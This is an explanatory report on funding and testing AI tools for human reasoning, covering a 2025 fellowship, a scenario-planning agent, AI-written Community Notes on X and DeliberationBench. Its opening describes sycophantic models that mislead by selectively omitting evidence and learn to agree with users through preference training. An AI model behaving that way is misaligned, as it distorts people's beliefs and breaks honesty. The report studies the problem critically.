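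An answer can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Suppose an official who favours restricting DNA synthesisers asks a model whether the manufacturers' objections are reasonable. The model replies with four accurate paragraphs but leaves out the one study that supports the manufacturers. She sees nothing wrong, and a fact-checker would pass every sentence. In *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, the AI critic Marcus quotes a paper that distinguishes hallucinations, which introduce falsehoods, from sycophancy, which biases the selection of what people see.

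A model can become sycophantic without anyone at the company wanting it to. Developers commonly refine a model by asking people which of two answers they prefer and training it to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Business reasons then make this harder to undo. Rozado points out in *The Age of AI Flattery* that AI companies need widespread adoption and a return on very large investments. A company that chose between two versions of a model by user satisfaction would tend to release the more agreeable one. Users enjoy the agreement at once, but the harm from a bad decision comes later and often falls on someone else. Users also never see what a franker model would have told them, so they can't tell how much harm the flattery did.

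A company may have reasons to want a model to be less frank. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* warns that developers will be tempted to train away any concerns their models express about AI development. It gives no example of a company doing this.

AI companies do have a commercial reason to make their models accurate. Banks and hospitals lose money when their advice is wrong, and a company with a reputation for honest models could charge them more. Companies also have reason to avoid heavy flattery. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT much more flattering, published an account of what went wrong, and began to measure sycophancy. But markets could still reward mild sycophancy, as Coefficient Giving believes they do, because customers can punish a company only for faults they notice.

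To make the faults easier to notice, Coefficient Giving wanted evaluators to publish their results somewhere accessible and keep adding new models, in the hope of starting a "race to the top" among developers. Discussing the paper *AI Tools for Existential Security* on Forethought's podcast, Vaintrob similarly hoped that companies would be proud of a good score on a test of how much better informed people are after using an AI product.

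This hope is in some tension with the idea that companies will neglect the work. If a public score is enough to make them compete on honesty, much of the problem is missing information, and a fairly cheap test might do more good than a rival product.

### Benefits that nobody pays for

Markets tend to undersupply public goods, which people can benefit from without paying and without leaving less for others. Vaintrob and the podcast's host discussed an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when schools kept their windows closed because few people understood how much ventilation mattered. A trusted AI adviser might have pointed this out early. Children in well-ventilated classrooms would have benefited even if their parents had never heard of the adviser, and no company could have charged those parents for it.

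A provenance tracer has the same problem. Once one ministry has used it to find that a much-repeated industry figure comes from a survey of forty customers, every other ministry can learn this for free. Each ministry therefore has a reason to wait for another to buy the tool first.

None of the sources spells out this argument for reasoning tools in general. Vaintrob used the term "public good" for the management of existential risk, and applied it to cybersecurity. The host was sceptical even about cybersecurity, arguing that AI companies would surely spend billions to protect themselves if money could do it, and that the people who worry about existential risk are a tiny group compared with the cybersecurity industry. Vaintrob did not know how well AI companies were doing on security, but maintained that governments were clearly investing too little and suggested that biology companies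 might be too.

The host's scepticism also applies to reasoning tools. A ministry that would save money by catching a bad statistic has a reason to buy a tracer, even if other ministries benefit for free. The public-goods argument implies that there will be too few tools, not that there will be none.

AI companies are not the whole market. Elicit, for instance, found private investors for its research assistant. Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* gives a version of the neglect argument when it says that avoiding the risks of AI will take something different from default AI training. Elicit has an interest in people believing this. The company also divides the field into projects that "raise the ceiling", by pushing human understanding further than before, and projects that "raise the floor", by helping everyone in society to reason better. Investors will probably prefer the first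 kind, because its customers are professionals with budgets. If so, grants should do more good when spent on the second.

Some institutions are slow to buy tools that would benefit them. Finnveden guessed that forecasting methods had not spread further among human professionals because professions are slow to change their habits and because the methods, though helpful, don't let a newcomer who uses them beat an experienced professional who doesn't. A company looking at such a market would see very little demand. Finnveden expected AI forecasting to spread more easily, since people already score AI systems numerically and the systems' advantages would eventually be too large to ignore. If so, the slowness is temporary, but it could last through the years that the funders care about most.

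There may also be little demand because people don't especially want to be right. A commenter on *AI for Epistemics* suggested that most of the task may be getting more people to try to understand things accurately. Vaintrob had a related worry about how to get people to look at a tool that would grade pundits' past statements. A grant can make such a tool free, but that won't help much if people would rather not know how often their favourite commentator has been wrong.

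### Neutral outsiders on purchased models

Outside developers can pay an AI company for access to a model instead of training their own, and spend their money on the rest of the tool. They may also find it easier to win trust. *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that a builder's incentives affect a tool through thousands of small design decisions and choices about pricing and access. If an AI company's fact-checker cleared the company of a safety failure, readers would have good reason to doubt the verdict even if it was correct.

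An independent tool still depends partly on that company, though, if it runs on the company's model. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether people would trust the underlying models not to be subtly biased. The reply acknowledged that this might still hold back some applications, and suggested updating the models, adjusting their instructions, and testing them for "epistemic virtue". A developer could also put each question to models from several companies, although that wouldn't reveal a bias they all share.

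The funders aren't neutral on every subject either. FLF is affiliated with an institute that campaigns on AI policy, so a sceptic could doubt an FLF-funded tool's answers about AI risk for much the same reason they might doubt those of an AI company's tool. Finnveden suggested a way to earn trust without a neutral party, in which organisations with different political loyalties each check an AI system's methods, or each train their own truth-seeking system, and see whether their results agree. This would cost far more than one independent fact-checker, but people on each side could rely on an organisation they already trust.

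Trust may matter more than the software. Forethought's 2025 paper lists "building a trusted brand" among the ways to bring a tool into use, which is different work from programming. If a competitor can copy the code in a month but needs ten years to earn a reputation, a grant that pays only for code funds the easier part. People already use the AI companies' assistants every day, an advantage often missed in discussions of neutrality, while an outsider may deserve more trust but have no users.

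For this reason, several of the people who made the case for reasoning tools also wanted to work through the companies. Vaintrob wanted to improve the platforms people already use. Finnveden suggested starting some projects inside AI companies, where a team could see unreleased models and plan around them, and where its first users would be people whose decisions matter a great deal. Finnveden also suggested that an outside team could consult a company's staff and try to impress them. If the outside team later fell behind, people at the company might continue the work or give the team special access to their models. In the appendices to the 2025 paper, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that showing the value of an application can change what the market rewards.

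Persuading a company could therefore achieve more than building any outside tool, since one change to a popular assistant reaches all its users. But the company can reverse the change just as quickly if it proves unpopular, and outsiders may not hear about it. *AI for AI for Epistemics* proposes, as a compromise, that organisations with less money and better incentives concentrate on publicly evaluating tools that others build. This suits outsiders because evaluation costs less than development and is more valuable when it comes from someone other than the developer.

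### How much sooner a grant delivers a tool

Even if companies neglect these tools, a grant is worthwhile only if having them sooner matters. The 2025 paper argued that it does because a protective tool may need to arrive before a particular danger. *AI for Epistemics* adds that early progress may compound, because good reasoning tools help people recognise what improves their reasoning, and so choose and build better tools, while misleading ones make this harder. The essay also allows that some forces may correct mistakes, and it doesn't estimate how strong either effect is.

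The *counterfactual speed-up* is how much earlier a tool exists because of a grant. It is the number of months from when the grant-funded tool is ready to when the market would have supplied one, or zero if the market would have supplied one first.

In an invented example, a funder has $300,000 for a team that needs six months to build a tool. The team could build a summariser that links each sentence to its source, or a provenance tracer for public consultations. AI companies would release such a summariser in two months anyway, but would take three years to supply the tracer.

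| | Summariser | Provenance tracer |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies would supply it | Month 2 | Month 36 |
| The grant-funded version is ready | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| **Counterfactual speed-up** | **0 months** | **30 months** |
| Cost per month gained | No gain | $10,000 |

The grant for the summariser buys nothing, however good the software is. Even a team that could finish either tool in one month would give people only one extra month of use from the summariser, compared with 35 from the tracer. The summariser could still be the better choice, but only if a month of using it were worth at least 35 times as much as a month of using the tracer. That is possible, because far more people might use it.

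The 30-month estimate is too optimistic because the funder can't know when companies will act. If a new general model can trace sources well by month 12, the speed-up will be only six months. If there is a 40% chance of that, the expected speed-up falls to 20.4 months (60% of 30 plus 40% of 6). If half of such projects also fail, it falls to 10.2 months.

The tool also has to stay in service. If the money for upkeep runs out a year after launch, users get at most 12 months from it, even if companies take until month 36 to offer a replacement. The expected gain then falls from 10.2 months of use to 4.8, at $62,500 a month. This is still much better than nothing, but it is less than a sixth of the original 30 months.

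The funder could instead spend the $300,000 on a public test of how well AI products trace sources. Suppose the test has a 10% chance of persuading a company to release its own tracer in month 12 instead of month 36. The test makes no difference in the 40% of cases where a tracer would have arrived by month 12 anyway, so the expected speed-up is 10% of 60% of 24 months, or 1.44 months. That is less than a third of the speed-up from the outside tool. But the test would do more good if the company's tracer had a little over three times as many users as the outside tool and each user benefited equally. A large AI company could probably reach that many users.

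The 10% is the weakest number here. Finnveden favoured trying to impress companies with early demonstrations and tests, but was unsure whether these would sway anyone more than a general sense of how clever the models had become.

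## The Future of Life Foundation's 2025 fellowship

Less than three months after Forethought published its March 2025 paper, FLF was taking applications from people who wanted to build the kinds of tool the paper described. FLF's announcement, *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, makes the ambitious claim that the twelve-week prototyping programme "could be decisive in averting existential risk".

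FLF hoped that better tools would help leaders follow events and coordinate, which could calm a race between rivals or stop a small, well-organised group from exploiting everyone else. It addressed this argument to people who fear a sudden catastrophe as well as those who fear a gradual one. FLF did not ask applicants in the announcement to show that their tool would otherwise arrive too late, although the timing argument depends on this.

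### Part research fellowship, part incubator

The fellowship ran from 14 July to 3 October 2025. FLF described it as "somewhere between a research fellowship and a startup incubator". Fellows began with a workshop, then explored possible applications, wrote roadmaps and built prototypes. Each had a compute budget of $5,000 on top of the stipend. At the end they presented their work to possible funders, including FLF, which said it might keep supporting some projects or help fellows start new organisations.

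The research and start-up halves of this design reward different things. A research fellow who spends three months finding out that a tool isn't worth building has a useful result, but a start-up founder needs a tool that works, or at least looks as if it will. Because the programme ended with a presentation to funders, fellows probably had more reason to polish a demonstration than to report that a tool wasn't worth building. A pure research fellowship, though, might have produced essays about tools that nobody then built.

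FLF's job listing, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, invited professionals, entrepreneurs and people early in their careers to apply from anywhere in the world. The work was full-time, but not all fellows had to move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where the office was. Applications closed on 9 June, five weeks before the start, which probably made it harder for people with long notice periods to take part.

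Gordon Brander, one of the fellows, had been working on related ideas for years. According to the archive of Brander's newsletter, Squishy Computer, an earlier venture called Subconscious raised its first investment in 2022. It aimed to "amplify intelligence" with a decentralised network of knowledge. Brander wound it down in May 2024 and a month later turned the newsletter into a personal lab notebook on AI and other subjects. Brander already thought such tools mattered, and FLF paid for time to work on one.

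FLF's total stipend bill was probably somewhere between $600,000 and $1.3 million. This is an estimate, which assumes one stipend for each of roughly 25 projects:

- 25 × $25,000 = $625,000
- 25 × $50,000 = $1,250,000

Each project with a second fellow would add $25,000 to $50,000 to the estimate, and compute would add as much as $125,000 if every project used its full budget. The estimate also leaves out the office, the workshop and FLF's own staff. Even so, FLF paid for about 25 attempts with roughly what Coefficient Giving was prepared to spend on one large project. That is a cheap way to look for useful tools when nobody knows which will work, as long as somebody pays to continue the good ones.

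### What the fellows built

The projects covered fact-checking, foresight, group decisions, negotiation and the evaluation of AI models. They included AI-written Community Notes, Deliberation Markets, Chord, Negotiation Station, an evaluation called DeliberationBench, and Polis 2.0, a new version of an established program for finding agreement in large groups.

So was the Society Library, a nonprofit that maps public controversies. Its maps break a dispute into claims, arguments and evidence, so that a reader can see which objection answers which claim. This is the argument mapper from the health ministry example, applied to public debates instead of a government consultation. Language models suit the work because much of it is clerical, such as reading thousands of pages, pulling out each claim and noticing when two people have made the same point in different words. The Society Library's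 mapping and Polis both predate the fellowship, so FLF was partly paying to add AI to existing projects.

### Deep Future

Brander's project, Deep Future, is an AI agent for scenario planning. A scenario planner describes several plausible futures and looks for a plan that would work in most of them, instead of planning a single path towards a goal. In Squishy Computer's *Deep Future*, published on 9 October 2025, six days after the fellowship ended, Brander traces the method to the Cold War, when the US military and the research organisation RAND adapted ideas from game theory and systems theory.

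Brander divides the work into seven stages:

1. *Framing.* The user settles on a question with a time limit, such as what cancer research will look like in ten years.
2. *Scanning.* The researcher, human or AI, lists the social, technological, economic, environmental and political forces already causing change, along with the main actors.
3. *Structural analysis.* The researcher ranks the forces by impact and uncertainty, separates fast changes from slow ones, and looks for feedback loops.
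4. *Choosing scenarios.* The researcher picks a few forces that are both powerful and uncertain, and combines their possible outcomes.
5. *Developing scenarios.* Each combination becomes a description of a possible future and of how people might behave in it.
6. *Signposts.* The researcher lists early signs that one of the scenarios is coming true, and tracks them.
7. *Strategy.* The user looks for actions that would help in many of the scenarios, and prepares contingency plans for the rest.

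The health ministry could use this method for DNA synthesisers. Suppose the two most important uncertainties are whether the machines become cheap and whether manufacturers install screening software. Crossing them gives four scenarios:

| | Machines stay expensive | Machines become cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturers install screening** | Few machines, nearly all screened. New restrictions add little. | Many machines, mostly screened. The ministry worries about old or altered ones. |
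| **Manufacturers don't install it** | Few machines, unscreened. The ministry can license each owner. | Many machines, unscreened. Licensing starts too late to reach most owners. |

A register of owners would be useful in all four cases, and the ministry could start one now. Strict licensing would be most useful in the bottom row. The price of the cheapest machine would be a good signpost, because a sharp fall would indicate a move to the right-hand column. The method requires no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody can forecast well, but also means the ministry can't use a Brier score to judge the scenarios.

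By October 2025 Brander's prototypes could guide a user through choosing a question, identifying forces, analysing their connections and recommending strategies. The agent has a memory, a few tools and a library of prompts adapted from established scenario methods. It decides when to return to an earlier stage, since scenario planning is rarely linear. Brander also described agents that would read the news continuously, update the scenarios and alert the user when a signpost appeared, which used to require a team of researchers.

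The post opens with an imagined analysis of rare-earth minerals that takes fifteen minutes instead of several days. Brander calls the early results "not as good as an experienced facilitator" but argues that speed partly makes up for this, because people could plan for more questions and do it more often. That is plausible for a question that would otherwise get no analysis, but less persuasive for a decision about dangerous viruses, where a ministry can wait a few days. The post reports no test of the agent against a facilitator, so the comparison is the maker's own impression of a prototype.

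The method is recommended for times when forecasting fails, but it relies on a forecast itself, and more speed won't fix that. Brander says mapping forces is not speculative, because if they are causing change today, "we know they will drive change tomorrow." Yet the price of synthesisers could stop falling because a component runs short, and a force that nobody has noticed yet won't appear in the scan. Deep Future is meant to let users trace each assumption back to the event or trend behind it, which helps them check what the agent found but not what it missed. FLF's own researcher Oliver Sourbut similarly warns in his MATS mentor profile that language models applied naively to foresight will "at best reinforce existing assumptions".

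### Does automating the exercise lose the point of it?

A reader of Forethought's newsletter with experience of scenario planning made a different objection, to the general idea of "scenario planning on tap". The reader argued that the final report is often the least valuable part and may go unread, and that most of the benefit comes from putting the right people in a room and making them think about the future for a while. If software does the thinking, the reader warned, decision-makers may get worse at imagining alternatives and feel less concern for future generations. They may also accept the software's four options as the only ones, because nobody with inside knowledge was there to suggest a fifth. The reader added that many British civil servants are trained in these techniques, and that the training might look like a needless expense once software could do the exercise.

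The respondent agreed with much of this and said that Brander, described as a "peripheral" colleague, took a similar view. The respondent concluded that developers should build tools that help people do far more scenario planning, instead of treating a finished set of scenarios as the product. The reader accepted this aim but asked whether a busy organisation would spend the time it saved on more planning, and supposed that careful design could solve this problem. Design alone may not be enough, because the ministry's managers decide how their staff use that time.

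The objection matters most for organisations that already hold good workshops. A town council that would never have hired a facilitator might learn something new from even a mediocre set of scenarios. Deep Future could therefore help the council but harm the ministry. A trial could check for this by giving some planning teams the agent, some a facilitator and some both, then asking every team a month later which risks it had considered and what it had changed.

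In a later Squishy Computer post, *deep future on the orthogonal bet*, Brander describes the product a little differently, as an engine that "stress-tests your strategies against simulated futures". This may answer part of the objection, because users must have done some thinking to bring a strategy for testing, which they don't need to do before asking for scenarios.

### After the fellowship

In early 2026, FLF said in a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter that several projects from the 2025 cohort were continuing, "in several cases with FLF's support". FLF did not name the continuing projects or say which projects had become organisations and which had stopped. It also gave no number, and "several" out of roughly 25 could mean a fifth or half.

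Deep Future was one of the projects that continued. When a reader asked for a concrete example of on-demand scenario planning, the reply linked to Deep Future's website. Brander had offered access to a limited number of "founding partners" and a waiting list to everyone else, so some people outside the project may well have used it. Neither of Brander's posts gives the number of users or describes a decision the tool changed.

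Sourbut discussed FLF's work in January 2026 on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better (with Oly Sourbut)*. According to an automated summary by Video Highlight, Sourbut said FLF supports work on scenario planning and on AI assistance for Community Notes. In both, AI would do research to inform decisions that people make. Sourbut conceded that there is a "demand problem" for tools that help people find the truth, but thought demand varied a good deal by setting. Sourbut had gathered from a conversation with a member of parliament that institutions urgently needed to make better decisions, and former colleagues in government wanted tools they could trust. Sourbut also expected people to adopt a tool quickly if it fitted into something they already used, as Community Notes does on X.

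This is encouraging but weak evidence. A politician can say that institutions need to make better decisions without agreeing to buy anything, and it takes people more effort to use a new scenario-planning website than to read a note under a post they are already reading. If Sourbut is right about what gets adopted, the projects attached to existing platforms had an advantage over those that had to find their own users.

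Another reader of the newsletter raised a problem that no fellow could fix, which was that even if a model were perfectly fair, half of the people it was meant to help might think it leaned left and the other half might think it leaned right. The reader suggested building a separate language model for all of these projects and publishing everything used to train it. A compute budget of $5,000 would cover little of that. Publishing a finished model without its training data would be cheaper, but Sourbut compared this on the podcast to releasing a compiled program, which people can run but can't easily inspect. A small team could more realistically limit how much users have to trust the model. Community Notes does this by having human raters decide on each note, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

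In the same early 2026 reply, FLF said it was considering more fellowships but was "currently uncertain". It does not appear to have announced a second one by December 2026. It ran a prize contest that year instead, and Sourbut took on researchers through MATS, a separate mentoring programme for people entering AI safety. Sourbut's MATS projects address many of the same topics as the fellowship, including shared standards of evidence, high-stakes negotiation and scenario planning for institutions. For the work on human reasoning, Sourbut usually wants people who can build software. Sourbut offers each project a few hours a week, much less than FLF gave a whole cohort in 2025.

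### How much a count of projects can tell a funder

The simplest measure of the fellowship, the number of projects still running, would overstate its effect because some teams would have carried on without it, as the Society Library presumably would have. If, purely for illustration, 10 of the 25 projects were active a year later, FLF would have spent about $94,000 in stipends per active project, at the midpoint of the estimate above. If six of those ten would have continued anyway, the money would account for only four, at about $234,000 each.

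FLF could roughly estimate the missing number by tracking the applicants it nearly accepted. If they were about as likely as the fellows to still be building similar tools, the fellowship probably changed little. If they were much less likely, it probably mattered, although part of the gap would come from FLF choosing people who were going to succeed anyway. FLF has not published such a comparison.

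Whether a project survives is also partly FLF's decision. If a project continues because FLF keeps paying for it, that shows that FLF still believes in a project it chose. Money from a customer or an unconnected funder would be better evidence. Counting survivors can also understate what the programme achieved. A fellow who learned in twelve weeks that an idea was bad, and then went to work on a better one, would count as a failure. And a project that would have happened anyway might have happened a year later, so the fellowship could have sped up even the six survivors in the example.

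Brander had been interested in AI for planning for years, but in October 2025 had been building Deep Future for only "the past couple of months", so the work began during the fellowship. FLF's money may therefore have led Brander to build the tool sooner, even if Brander would eventually have built something like it. How much that was worth depends on whether the tool helps anyone plan better, which a presentation to funders can't establish. At least four of the other projects later ran their own tests.

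## Four fellowship projects and what their tests showed

AI-written Community Notes had the most public test. Nathan Young and Robert Gordon built a program that drafts corrections to misleading posts on X, where volunteers vote on which corrections everyone else sees. The results are hard to interpret without knowing how X uses those votes, because it does not simply count them.

### How X chooses which notes to show

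Volunteers write short notes with links to sources, and they rate one another's notes. A rating of "helpful" is worth 1 and "not helpful" is worth 0. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that Twitter developed before it became X, when Community Notes still had the name Birdwatch. It predicts every rating with one formula:

*predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)*

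- μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i_u is how lenient a particular rater is.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.
- i_n is the note's own helpfulness, the approval that leniency and shared viewpoint can't explain. This number decides whether X shows the note.

The algorithm infers viewpoints from which people tend to rate the same notes alike, without being given anyone's politics. In practice, negative values correspond to the left and positive values to the right. The algorithm chooses all the numbers at once to minimize the squared prediction errors, with a penalty for large values. This penalty is five times as heavy on a note's own helpfulness as on viewpoints (0.15 against 0.03), so the algorithm accounts for ratings by viewpoint wherever it can, and a note's helpfulness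 score reflects only the remainder. In the 2022 version, Twitter showed notes that scored at least 0.40 and marked those at −0.08 or below as unhelpful. Notes in between needed more ratings.

Suppose a post says that benchtop DNA synthesisers have already caused an outbreak. Note A says that no outbreak has happened and that the author wants to regulate everything. Note B says only that health agencies have recorded no such outbreak, and links to their data. Ten people rate each note. To simplify the arithmetic, let μ be 0.2, let every rater be equally lenient (i_u = 0), and fix viewpoints at −1 for the left and +1 for the right.

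| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the right | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Helpful ratings from the left | 0 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Total | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Note's viewpoint (f_n) | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Note's own helpfulness (i_n)** | **0.29** | **0.59** |
| Result | Stays hidden | X shows it |

A simple vote would treat the two notes equally. For Note A, the formula predicts a rating of 0.2 + 0.29 + 0.50 = 0.99 from a rater on the right and 0.2 + 0.29 − 0.50 = −0.01 from one on the left, which almost perfectly matches the real ratings. Shared viewpoint explains much of Note A's success, so the note's own score falls short of 0.40. Viewpoint explains none of Note B's success, so the formula does not lower its score.

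In Twitter's own surveys, the algorithm worked better than a supermajority vote. People who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes with at least 84% helpful votes. That comparison used only 38 notes. In a later survey with new notes, the reduction for the algorithm's notes was about 26%. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did.

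The method also hides some good notes. If the left had disliked Note B for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, X would not have shown it. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute think tank, describes notes that X holds back because their support comes mainly from one side, even though most of their dozens of ratings are positive. The 2022 version also ignored raters whose early ratings matched the eventual verdict less than 66% of the time. This and a similar filter on note authors removed about half of all raters. These filters keep out vandals, but they can also exclude people who are right when most others are wrong.

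### AI may write notes but not rate them

Community Notes volunteers could not write notes fast enough to keep up with misleading posts. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes alongside people, with only people rating them. X adopted this arrangement and admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme, describe its entry test in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. X checks a new AI writer's latest 50 notes before letting it publish any. At least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. X also scores the notes with a model trained on past ratings, which predicts whether readers will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. By mid-2026, 65 accounts had begun this test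 and 32 had gone on to publish.

After that, an AI writer's daily limit depends on its "hit rate", the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. If raters find 15 notes in 100 helpful and 5 unhelpful, and reach no verdict on the other 80, the hit rate is 10% and the writer may publish 50 notes a day. At 20%, it may publish 500. Successful writers can also draw on longer lists of posts. The shortest list holds the roughly 430 posts a day with the most requests for a note, and the longest holds more than 24,000. These rules protect the raters' limited time now that programs can draft notes in bulk.

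### The first approved AI note

Young announced in *World's First AI Community Note* (2025) that the team's program had written the first AI note to win the raters' approval, and cited a lead engineer at X who credited it. The early version worked like this:

1. X passes on a post for which enough contributors have requested a note.
2. Perplexity, an AI search service, looks for relevant articles and summarises them.
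3. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 decides whether the post needs correcting and drafts a note of under 280 characters.
4. Claude reads the linked page and checks that it supports the note.
5. Claude rejects the draft if the post was sarcastic, if the correction is trivial, or if the note says that something did not happen.

The last rule deals with the program's most persistent fault. It had only a handful of search results to go on, yet it tended to state that events had not occurred. When rumours spread that President Trump had died, a bad draft called them false. The instructions give a better version, which says only that, according to Reuters, Trump was seen golfing on 29 August 2025. Readers can draw the conclusion themselves, and the note stays true whatever happened afterwards.

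X users saw the team's notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks, though this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, and Young still called the program "mediocre". Young also doubted that the team would have done the work without money from FLF and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. This is more direct evidence about a grant's effect than most of the fellowship's projects offer. But the grant can't have sped up AI notes as a whole by much, because X had already designed the programme and opened it to anyone. By that autumn it had eight AI writers, according to Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X*. The most prolific had published 1,143 notes, 174 of which raters had found helpful. FLF's money probably brought AI notes in general forward by a few weeks and produced a working example whose code others could read.

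### Do raters prefer AI notes?

Purnell's study covers the programme's first seven months, to March 2026, during which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. Raters approved 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. Most notes of both kinds never received enough ratings for a verdict. Among those that did, raters approved 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes. Raters praised the AI notes for being direct, neutral and well sourced, but often called them unnecessary.

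The gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality. AI writers receive posts that users have already flagged, while people may write about anything, including posts that hardly anyone sees. X also restricts AI writers whose notes do badly, so the better programs write most of the AI notes.

A comparison on the same posts at first produced the opposite result. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the posts it had covered. X showed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. But the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and two-thirds of the human notes on shared posts came first. Human notes therefore collected more ratings (a median of 51, against 22 for AI notes), and the algorithm lowers the score of notes with few ratings.

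Li and Bakker then analysed the 108,169 individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. They estimated that the advantage was about 0.095 among raters on the left but only about 0.01 among those on the right. On X, a note needs approval from both sides, so higher ratings from the centre and left will help AI notes less than the average advantage suggests. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher than human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18. The difference in how many would have qualified for display was too small to distinguish from chance.

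The AI writer did especially well on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. For a ministry, this suggests such a tool would be better at checking a claim about vaccines than at deciding whether a new video is genuine.

### X becomes the main author

By mid-2026 X had replaced outsiders as the main source of AI notes. In *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, Indicator counted eight AI accounts behind 50.3% of the notes shown in the first three weeks of May, and complained that a handful of hobbyists and researchers had taken over a project meant for the community. In June X's own program, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes shown, according to Miller and colleagues. They work for SpaceXAI, which also makes the Grok models that write the program's notes.

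The Community Writer has to pass the same tests as outside programs, and its advantage comes from better selection. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with an approved note, and two versions of Grok research and write the notes. Other models then reject weak drafts, for example by comparing a screenshot of the post with screenshots of the sources. After a note is posted, another model tracks its ratings and can delete it after as few as three ratings. As a result, the Community Writer produces more than half of the approved notes while using only 22% of all ratings.

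The programme has increased the supply of notes. The number approved each day rose by 86% in about a year. Among posts with an approved note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% only from people. In Purnell's data, the number of human notes stayed fairly steady as AI notes multiplied, though some people may have held back because an AI note was already there. More approved notes probably reduce the spread of misleading posts. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

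Most of the evidence on AI notes measures whether people approve of them, not whether they are true. One study of human notes about COVID-19 vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate, but it predates the AI writers. X trains its version of Grok on what people found helpful. If raters overlook a certain kind of mistake, this training won't remove it, and a program that writes half the notes can repeat it across the platform. Human raters can block a bad note, but they can't rate a correction that nobody has proposed, so whoever runs the main writer has much influence over which posts get corrected.

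Draft notes can also do harm before they are approved or rejected. Columbia Journalism Review reported that a draft note wrongly dated a video of a large protest in Boston to 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that has since disappeared. This could happen more often if people or programs write more drafts.

### DeliberationBench: comparing chatbots with human deliberation

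A note corrects one claim, but a conversation with a chatbot can change someone's view of a whole policy. People disagree about which policies are right, so it is difficult to say when such a change is for the better. To avoid that dispute, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tests whether a chatbot moves people's views in the same direction as a respected form of human discussion does.

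Their standard is the *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, and bring them together in small groups. The participants discuss the issue, question experts who disagree with each other, and then take the survey again. The difference between the two surveys shows how opinion changes when people have the time and information to think.

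Suppose such a poll raised average support for new nuclear plants from 5.5 to 6.5 out of 10, and lowered support for a wealth tax from 6.0 to 5.4. A chatbot would match the poll if people who discussed nuclear power with it became more favourable, and people who discussed the tax with it became less favourable. DeliberationBench uses four American polls from 2019 to 2023 to make this comparison for 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, climate, voting and chatbot behaviour.

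The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each person rated the proposals on one topic, chatted with one of six models, and rated the proposals again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their assigned topic. The rest talked about travel, as a control for the effects of answering the same questions twice or of using a chatbot at all.

The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said their views had changed. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots, although some of that will be ordinary inconsistency between two surveys. Proposals that gained support in the human polls also tended to gain support after the chats. This association was statistically significant for both sets of questions (p = 0.02 for politics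 and 0.01 for chatbots), and the researchers found no sign of it in the travel group. The p-values measure how surprising the pattern would be if there were no real link, not how closely the chatbots matched the polls.

Deliberative polls reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the chatbot conversations left it practically unchanged, and opinions overall were slightly more spread out afterward. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more sycophantic than a human opponent would be, but they did not test this. The conversations may also have had nothing to do with the wider spread, since the difference from the travel group was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

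The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some much more than others. But the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between two models, because about 3,070 people were spread over six models and twelve topics, leaving only around 43 people for each model on each topic.

### Are deliberative polls a fair standard?

The case for the polls is that people who disagree about a wealth tax may still agree on a fair way to discuss one. Participants hear from opponents and see evidence they would not have looked for, and nobody tells them what to conclude. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the standard is imperfect. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing, and the idea of legitimacy behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy. The polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had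 changed since the last poll.

A more serious problem is that the benchmark compares only the results of deliberation, while the reasons for trusting a deliberative poll all concern its process. A chatbot that raised support for nuclear power with an invented statistic would score as well as one that used accurate figures. A chatbot might also lose marks for telling people something that the experts in 2021 did not know. Hewitt and colleagues recognise that similar results can come from different causes, and advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

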